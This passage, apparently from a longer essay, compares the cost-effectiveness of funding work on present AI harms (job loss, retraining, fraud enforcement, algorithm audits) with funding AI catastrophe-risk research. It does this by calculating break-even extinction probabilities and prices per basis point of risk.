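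Another method is to work out how much fair treatment would have to be worth for a programme to match the other projects. Suppose a $1 million programme stops 10,000 people from being treated unfairly and has no other benefit. It matches the invented anti-fraud unit if fair treatment is worth $1,000 to each person, or 0.01 healthy years on Coefficient Giving's scale. It matches the toy catastrophe project if fair treatment is worth $40,000, or 0.4 healthy years. Under the moderate doubts about that project, the figure falls to $2,500. Many people would probably accept $1,000 for a wrongly refused job, and some would accept $2,500, but $40,000 seems high for a typical case.

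Some people object to putting any price on preventing discrimination, on the grounds that people have a right to equal treatment and a price implies an employer could discriminate if it paid enough. This is a strong reason for an employer not to discriminate, whatever it costs. It is less useful to a regulator that has one analyst and must choose which violations to pursue. The regulator could avoid using dollars by comparing options by the number and seriousness of violations prevented per hour, but it would still have to compare them. And if rights matter more than welfare, that applies to catastrophic risk too, since a company that recklessly causes a catastrophe also violates the rights of everyone it kills.

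### How many jobs AI has eliminated

Evidence on job losses depends heavily on which workers researchers study. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours.

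Both results could be right. If companies keep their current staff but hire fewer beginners, the loss shows up among young people and barely among those already employed. Announced layoffs provide a third source of evidence, with the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counting about 55,000 American job cuts in 2025 that employers attributed to AI, out of 1.2 million. Employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or keep quiet about its role. All this evidence is about systems from 2025 or earlier, so losses from newer ones could be larger.

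### What a lost job costs

In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), Davis and von Wachter followed American men who had held their jobs for at least three years before a mass layoff. Over their remaining careers, the men lost an average of 1.4 years' earnings if they were laid off when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' if it was above 8%. For someone earning $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 or $140,000. If each of the 55,000 job cuts in Challenger's count cost a worker $70,000, the total would be about $3.9 billion.

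Job loss may also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, estimated that a man displaced at 40 loses 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. On Coefficient Giving's scale, $70,000 in lost earnings equals 0.7 healthy years, so the health effect could matter more than the income effect. If both are counted, preventing 23 to 29 such job losses does as much good as saving one life.

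These estimates probably overstate the harm from a typical AI-related layoff. The mortality study covered men in Pennsylvania in the 1970s and 1980s, when heavy industry was declining. Many workers have held their jobs for less than three years and have less to lose. Neither study measured the loss to a graduate who can't find a first job.

### Training, wage insurance and trade assistance

Training works best when it prepares people for particular jobs that employers need to fill. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomised trials of such training and found that it raised earnings by about 10% to 40%. Year Up, a one-year programme for people aged 18 to 24, costs about $28,000 per participant and raised earnings by at least $7,000 a year. Over six years, that comes to at least $42,000, or $1.50 per dollar spent. If participants would otherwise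 earn $25,000 a year, the gain counts double, at $3 or more per dollar.

These programmes choose motivated applicants, and most of the people they train are young or poorly paid, so a 50-year-old accountant may gain less. Some participants may also take jobs that other people would otherwise have got, as a large French trial of job-search help found in 2013.

Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme, is closer to what workers displaced by AI would need. It paid for retraining and extended unemployment benefits for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient or strict officials. Approved workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years. If we assume the programme cost $25,000 per worker, each dollar spent raised their earnings by about $2.

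An earlier evaluation by the research company Mathematica (2012) reached the opposite conclusion, estimating a net cost to society of about $54,000 per participant. It followed people for only four years, and they spent much of that time training instead of working. It also compared participants with similar workers who didn't take part, a weaker method than Hyman's. Hyman found that the yearly gain had faded by the tenth year, so following people beyond that point would not add much.

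Wage insurance pays workers part of the difference if they take a new job at lower pay. The American version covered older workers displaced by trade and paid up to half the difference for two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and below the age limit. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the programme paid for itself by raising tax revenue and reducing spending on other benefits.

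Economists measure this with the marginal value of public funds, the benefit to recipients divided by the net cost to the government. When the net cost is zero or less, the ratio is effectively infinite, so a government should run the programme before almost anything else. A donor who paid for the same insurance would get none of the tax revenue back, so the return on the donation would be much lower.

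The table uses income-weighted dollars and leaves out the value of fair treatment.

| Use of the money | Benefit per $1 | Cost per life-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital algorithm audit, on the assumptions above | $40 | $125,000 |
| The same, if one audit in ten succeeds | $4 | $1.25 million |
| Mortgage enforcement that removes a tenth of the gap | $5.60 | $890,000 |
| Year Up | $3 | $1.7 million |
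| Invented anti-fraud unit | $10 | $500,000 |

### Moving other people's money

A donor can't provide wage insurance to a whole country but can pay for a campaign to persuade the government to do so. The expected return is

**(increase in the chance of passing × yearly net benefit × years × share that survives enforcement) ÷ cost of the campaign**

Suppose a $2 million campaign raises the chance of passing a law by 2 percentage points, and the law would produce $300 million a year in net benefits for five years. If the law is fully enforced, the campaign returns $15 per dollar, ten times Year Up's return before income weighting. If enforcement is as weak as in New York, where the city found one problem for every 17 that the auditors found, the return falls to about 90 cents per dollar.

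To calculate the net benefit, we have to subtract the good the government would otherwise have done with the money. If a law moves $1 billion from one programme to an equally good one, the campaign for it has no net benefit, however little it cost.

The hardest number to estimate is how much a campaign raises a bill's chance of passing. Analysts can start from the record of similar proposals. Fewer than one in twenty bills introduced in the US Congress become law, though a bill with powerful sponsors has much better odds. Forecasters can then estimate the chance with and without the campaign. After a law passes, evaluators can ask officials what persuaded them, but every group that campaigned has a reason to claim credit. If ten groups each say they raised the chance by 20 percentage points, their claims add up to 200 points, when the total increase can't be more than 100.

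A funder can't tell from one campaign whether it raised a law's chance of passing by 2 percentage points or 0.2, although the return differs tenfold. A long record can help, but 50 campaigns that each add 2 points should produce only one extra law in total. The funder would need many more campaigns to distinguish their effect from luck. Donors to policy work on present harms therefore also rely on small, uncertain probabilities, though usually not as small as those in catastrophe research.

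People who want to prevent catastrophe can use the same leverage. If a $2 million campaign adds 2 percentage points to the chance that a government spends $1 billion a year on safety research for five years, it moves an expected $100 million, or $50 for each dollar spent. If that research saves lives at the toy project's $12,500 each, the campaign costs $250 per life saved, before subtracting what the money would have done elsewhere. A bill on present harms may be easier to pass because victims can testify for it. But a funder who compares a campaign for one cause with a direct programme for the other will mostly be measuring the advantage of campaigns over programmes.

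## The extinction probability at which the balance tips

With $10 billion of spending over ten years and an elasticity of 0.01, a donor who could otherwise save a life for $4,500 should prefer catastrophe work if the chance of extinction in those ten years is above about 2.8%. An American agency with a programme that returns $10 per dollar should switch to catastrophe work if that chance is above about 0.0125%, counting everyone alive, or about 0.29%, counting only Americans.

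Nobody appears to have published break-even probabilities for work on present AI harms, so the ones here are original calculations. Most use p\* = S ÷ (elasticity × N × c), the formula from the start of the comparison. The last two rows of the table start from Jones's model instead.

| Rival use of the money | People counted | Assumptions about catastrophe work | Break-even probability (p\*) |
|---|---|---|---|
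| Health programme, $4,500 per life | 8 billion | S = $10 billion, elasticity 0.01 | 2.8% |
| The same | 8 billion | Elasticity 0.1 | 0.28% |
| The same | 8 billion | S = $100 billion | 28% |
| Programme returning $10 per $1 | 8 billion | S = $10 billion, elasticity 0.01 | 0.0125% |
| The same | 340 million | S = $10 billion, elasticity 0.01 | 0.29% |
| The same | Americans | Jones's curve, as published | 2.4% |
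| The same | Americans | Jones's curve, counting all ten years of spending | 24% |

The programme returning $10 per dollar is the hypothetical anti-fraud unit from earlier. Here a life is valued at a round $10 million, so the unit must spend $1 million to do as much good as saving one life. Under Coefficient Giving's conversion it had to spend $500,000, which is why p\* was 0.025% earlier.

### Why Jones's model gives a higher answer

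Jones finds that Americans should spend nothing on reducing the risk if the probability of extinction is below about 0.24%. This threshold assumes that the money would otherwise go to ordinary consumption, where a dollar buys a dollar's worth of benefit. If the money could instead go to a programme that returns $10 per dollar, safety spending would have to do ten times as well, so the threshold would rise to about 2.4%.

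Jones models Americans paying to protect themselves, so his 2.4% should be compared with the formula's 0.29%. Counting all ten years of spending instead of one raises his figure to 24%, more than 80 times the formula's.

Nearly all of that gap comes from different assumptions about how much risk each dollar removes. In the formula's round-number case, an extra $1 billion removes 0.1% of the risk. On Jones's curve, where spending a year of American GDP removes only a quarter of the risk, the first $1 billion removes about 0.0011%. Neither figure comes from evidence. The formula is probably more accurate for a decision about $1 million, since Jones chose his curve to describe spending in the trillions.

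An elasticity from Jones should be used only with the spending level it applies to. In his baseline case, the elasticity at the best budget is 0.275, which sounds far more hopeful than 0.01, but that budget is about $49 trillion in US spending over the decade. Combining 0.275 with today's spending would wrongly lower the break-even probability against health work from 2.8% to 0.1%.

The 0.28% limit from Growiec and Prettner isn't comparable with any of these values, because it concerns whether to develop the technology at all, not where to spend the next dollar.

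### Using reported figures

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers in the field, lists about $550 million in donations for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. Ten years at the 2026 rate would come to $18 billion. These figures exclude spending by AI companies and governments.

For present harms, the invented anti-fraud unit has a real counterpart in the FTC's consumer-protection enforcement. The FTC's *Annual Performance Report for Fiscal Year 2025* compares consumer savings with the cost of that enforcement. Consumers saved $12.90 per dollar spent in 2021, $9.40 in 2022, $7.10 in 2023, $7.30 in 2024 and $12.90 in 2025, an average of $9.92.

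This is the agency's own figure, and it is an average return, so additional funding may return less. It also covers much more than AI fraud. In 2025 the FTC won $1.5 billion in refunds from Amazon over claims that the company had enrolled people in Prime without their consent. A foundation that can count only AI-related harm should expect a much lower return, which would also lower p\*.

The next table uses two sets of assumptions about catastrophe work. The moderate set assumes $18 billion of spending and an elasticity of 0.03, which Todd's example implied. The pessimistic set assumes $50 billion of spending, to allow for companies, governments and new donors, and an elasticity of 0.001. Both count the 8 billion people now alive. The costs per life-equivalent for the present-harm programmes use income-weighted dollars, and several depend on the assumptions described with each programme.

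| Rival use of the money | Cost per life-equivalent | p\*, moderate | p\*, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health programme | $4,500 | 1.7% | Health work wins at any risk |
| Hospital algorithm audit | $125,000 | 0.060% | 5.0% |
| FTC enforcement, five-year average | $504,000 | 0.015% | 1.2% |
| Mortgage enforcement | $890,000 | 0.0084% | 0.70% |
| Hospital audit, if one in ten succeeds | $1.25 million | 0.0060% | 0.50% |
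| Level Up, reduced savings | $1.4 million | 0.0054% | 0.45% |
| Year Up job training | $1.7 million | 0.0044% | 0.37% |
| British refund rule, adjusted | $4.8 million | 0.0016% | 0.13% |

The superforecasters' estimate works out to about 0.05% per decade. At that probability, on the moderate assumptions, catastrophe work ranks ahead of every present-harm programme here except the successful hospital audit. So people who accept an elasticity of 0.03 should usually rank catastrophe work first, even if their estimates of the risk are very low.

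Under the pessimistic assumptions, however, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate should prefer all of the present-harm programmes to catastrophe work. At the tournament experts' 0.4% per decade, catastrophe work beats Year Up and the British rule, but not FTC enforcement. At the AI researchers' mean of about 1.5%, it loses only to health work and the successful audit.

### Which input moves the answer most

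A tenfold change in any input changes p\* tenfold, so the input with the widest plausible range matters most. The next table varies one input at a time from the moderate comparison with FTC enforcement, where p\* is 0.015%.

| Input | Range | p\* |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity | 0.09 to 0.001 | 0.005% to 0.45% |
| Which present-harm programme | British refund rule to successful hospital audit | 0.0016% to 0.060% |
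| People counted | 8 billion to 340 million | 0.015% to 0.35% |
| Spending over ten years | $10 billion to $100 billion | 0.008% to 0.083% |
| Money value of a life | $14.2 million to $5 million | 0.005% to 0.015% |

Of the inputs in the table, elasticity has the largest effect, changing p\* by a factor of 90. Its true range may be wider, since nobody can rule out zero. Two choices outside the table matter more. Replacing FTC enforcement with a health programme raises p\* about 110-fold, and counting 100 trillion future lives lowers it 12,500-fold. Those choices concern what a funder may support and whose welfare counts, which more research on AI wouldn't settle.

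People who already have an estimate of the risk can use the formula to find the elasticity they would need, which is the percentage of the risk that 1% more spending removes. With $18 billion of spending, someone who accepts the superforecasters' estimate of 0.05% should prefer catastrophe work to FTC enforcement if the elasticity is above 0.009. To prefer it to health work, they would need an elasticity of 1. At the tournament experts' 0.4%, the threshold for health work is 0.125, which is still above the published guesses of 0.03 to 0.09. At the AI researchers' mean of 1.5%, it is 0.033, so for them the choice between health and catastrophe work is close.

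Rethink Priorities tested its 2023 cross-cause model and found that, when the model allowed for a long future, the value of catastrophe work depended mainly on how long humanity survives and how fast its population expands. Even with 150,000 simulated outcomes, the estimated value could be positive in one run and negative in the next. By default, the model counts only the next thousand years. The break-even values here avoid this instability by leaving out the far future, but that makes them no use to a funder who thinks the far future is most of what matters.

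### If safety work sometimes makes things worse

If 30% of the safety projects that have any effect raise the risk, each by as much as each of the others lowers it, the expected benefit falls to 40% of what it would be without any harm. The break-even probability p\* then rises 2.5 times, from 0.015% to 0.037% against FTC enforcement and from 1.7% to 4.2% against health work. If 45% backfire, as in seven of Duffy's twelve scenarios, only a tenth of the benefit is left, and the two break-even values become 0.15% and 17%.

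If a backfire does 30% as much harm as a success does good, a 45% chance of backfiring multiplies p\* by only 2.4. If a backfire does 1.22 times as much harm as a success does good, the same 45% chance reduces the expected benefit to zero, and no extinction probability justifies the work.

The chance that safety work backfires may also be correlated with the size of the risk. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the risk is 0.1% and the work backfires 10% of the time, and a 50% chance that the risk is 20% and it backfires 55% of the time, because the problem is then much harder. The work does more harm than good, because nearly all the expected deaths come from the case where it usually backfires. Yet it looks well worth funding if one uses only the averages, a risk of about 10% and a 32.5% chance of backfiring. Rethink Priorities warns of a similar problem in its own model, which treats inputs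 as independent.

Present-harm work may lower catastrophic risk too. If a dollar of it reduces the risk a tenth as much as a dollar of successful safety work, p\* against FTC enforcement rises only from 0.015% to 0.017%. The effect is much larger when safety work can also backfire. If safety work has a 30% chance of raising the risk by as much as success would lower it, the same spillover raises p\* to 0.05%. If that chance is 45%, safety work and anti-fraud work reduce the risk equally per dollar on average, and anti-fraud work is the better choice at any extinction probability because it also saves people money.

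### If one later generation counts

Jones includes a version with one later generation, equal in size to the present one. He values a newborn's life at twice that of a 40-year-old, because the newborn has more years ahead, so the total value at stake triples. All the break-even probabilities then fall to a third of their previous level. The moderate figure drops to 0.005% against FTC enforcement and to 0.56% against health work, which is slightly above the tournament experts' estimate.

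Adding this generation cuts the share of Jones's simulations in which Americans should spend nothing from 33.1% to 15%. His published threshold for spending nothing falls from 0.24% to 0.08%, or from 2.4% to 0.8% after correcting the cost. The reduction should be smaller in a comparison with malaria nets, because many of the children whom nets save will have children of their own, who must also be counted.

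### What to pay for a basis point

Funders don't need the probability or the elasticity if they are willing to estimate directly how much a project lowers the risk. Each basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths, so a project that removes one basis point for less than $3.6 billion is more cost-effective than health work at $4,500 per life. The equivalent threshold for FTC enforcement is about $400 billion.

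*Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026) collects earlier prices of this kind. One forum commenter also compared the work with saving lives today and got $3.5 billion per basis point. Open Philanthropy had used $20 billion, and another commenter gave $100 million to $1 billion, based on intuition about what grants could achieve.

Some of these prices measure different things. The $3.5 billion is the most a donor should pay before switching to health work, but it is too much to pay for a safety project if another can do the same for $100 million. NunoSempere compares this with headphones, which might be worth $6,000 to someone who can buy an excellent pair for under $500. He suggests that a donor who has already chosen to work on existential risk should be eager to fund anything that removes a basis point of that risk for about $5.4 million.

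He also estimates a maximum of roughly $3 billion by imagining a project that employs tens of millions of people for years and removes the whole risk. He thinks anything costlier is probably grossly inefficient. A safety project could cost a hundred times that maximum and still do more good per dollar than FTC enforcement, if the agency counted everyone alive. That is a low standard for a donor who can give anywhere, because FTC enforcement is a programme in a rich country.

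A simpler published break-even comes from a forum discussion about whether AI safety needs future generations to justify it. One participant calculated that $500 million spent on health charities at $5,000 per life would save 100,000 people, so to match that, the same money spent on AI safety would have to cut extinction risk by 0.125 basis points. Another guessed that $500 million would remove 1% of the risk. Together these figures imply a break-even extinction probability of 0.125%, far below the 1.7% in the moderate case. Under the moderate assumptions, the same $500 million removes only about 0.08% of the risk, partly because the field already spends so much more.

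### An analyst's next year

The agency with one spare analyst can do the calculation in hours. The formula keeps its shape, with the total hours that people will work on the problem in place of S, and the hours of present-harm work needed to match saving one life in place of c:

**p\* = total safety hours ÷ (elasticity × N × hours per life-equivalent)**

If the analyst could prevent $1,000 of fraud losses per hour, about what Level Up appears to achieve, it would take 10,000 hours, or five and a half years of work, to match saving one life valued at $10 million. *Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* puts the number of people working on AI safety at about 2,000. If that number stays constant for ten years and each person works 1,800 hours a year, they will work 36 million hours in total.

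If the agency counts only Americans and uses an elasticity of 0.03, the break-even probability is about 0.035%. At a 1% risk, a year of average safety work saves about five American lives in expectation, while a year of work on fraud does as much good as saving 0.18 lives. With an elasticity of 0.001 at the same risk, the year of safety work saves 0.17 lives, which is almost equal to the value of the year on fraud.

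These figures assume that the analyst would be average at both jobs. Someone who has investigated payment fraud for ten years might prevent five times as much of it as the average investigator but contribute only a fifth as much to AI safety as the average researcher. The break-even probability then rises 25-fold, to 0.9%. With the lower elasticity it is 26%, and the analyst should almost certainly keep working on fraud.

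Someone else might have done the safety work anyway. If only 30% of the contribution is additional, as Hazem assumed, the break-even probability for an analyst who is average at both jobs rises from 0.035% to 0.12%. This assumes that nobody else would have taken over the fraud cases.

A commenter on the April estimate asked whether most safety researchers in fact work on product safety, which may do little to prevent extinction. The author replied that readers who think only 200 of the 2,000 researchers do useful work could adjust the estimate. If the field's total effect stays the same, each of the 200 has ten times the average effect and the other 1,800 have none. An analyst with an even chance of joining the useful group would have an expected effect five times the average, so the agency should find out which safety job is on offer before comparing it with fraud work.
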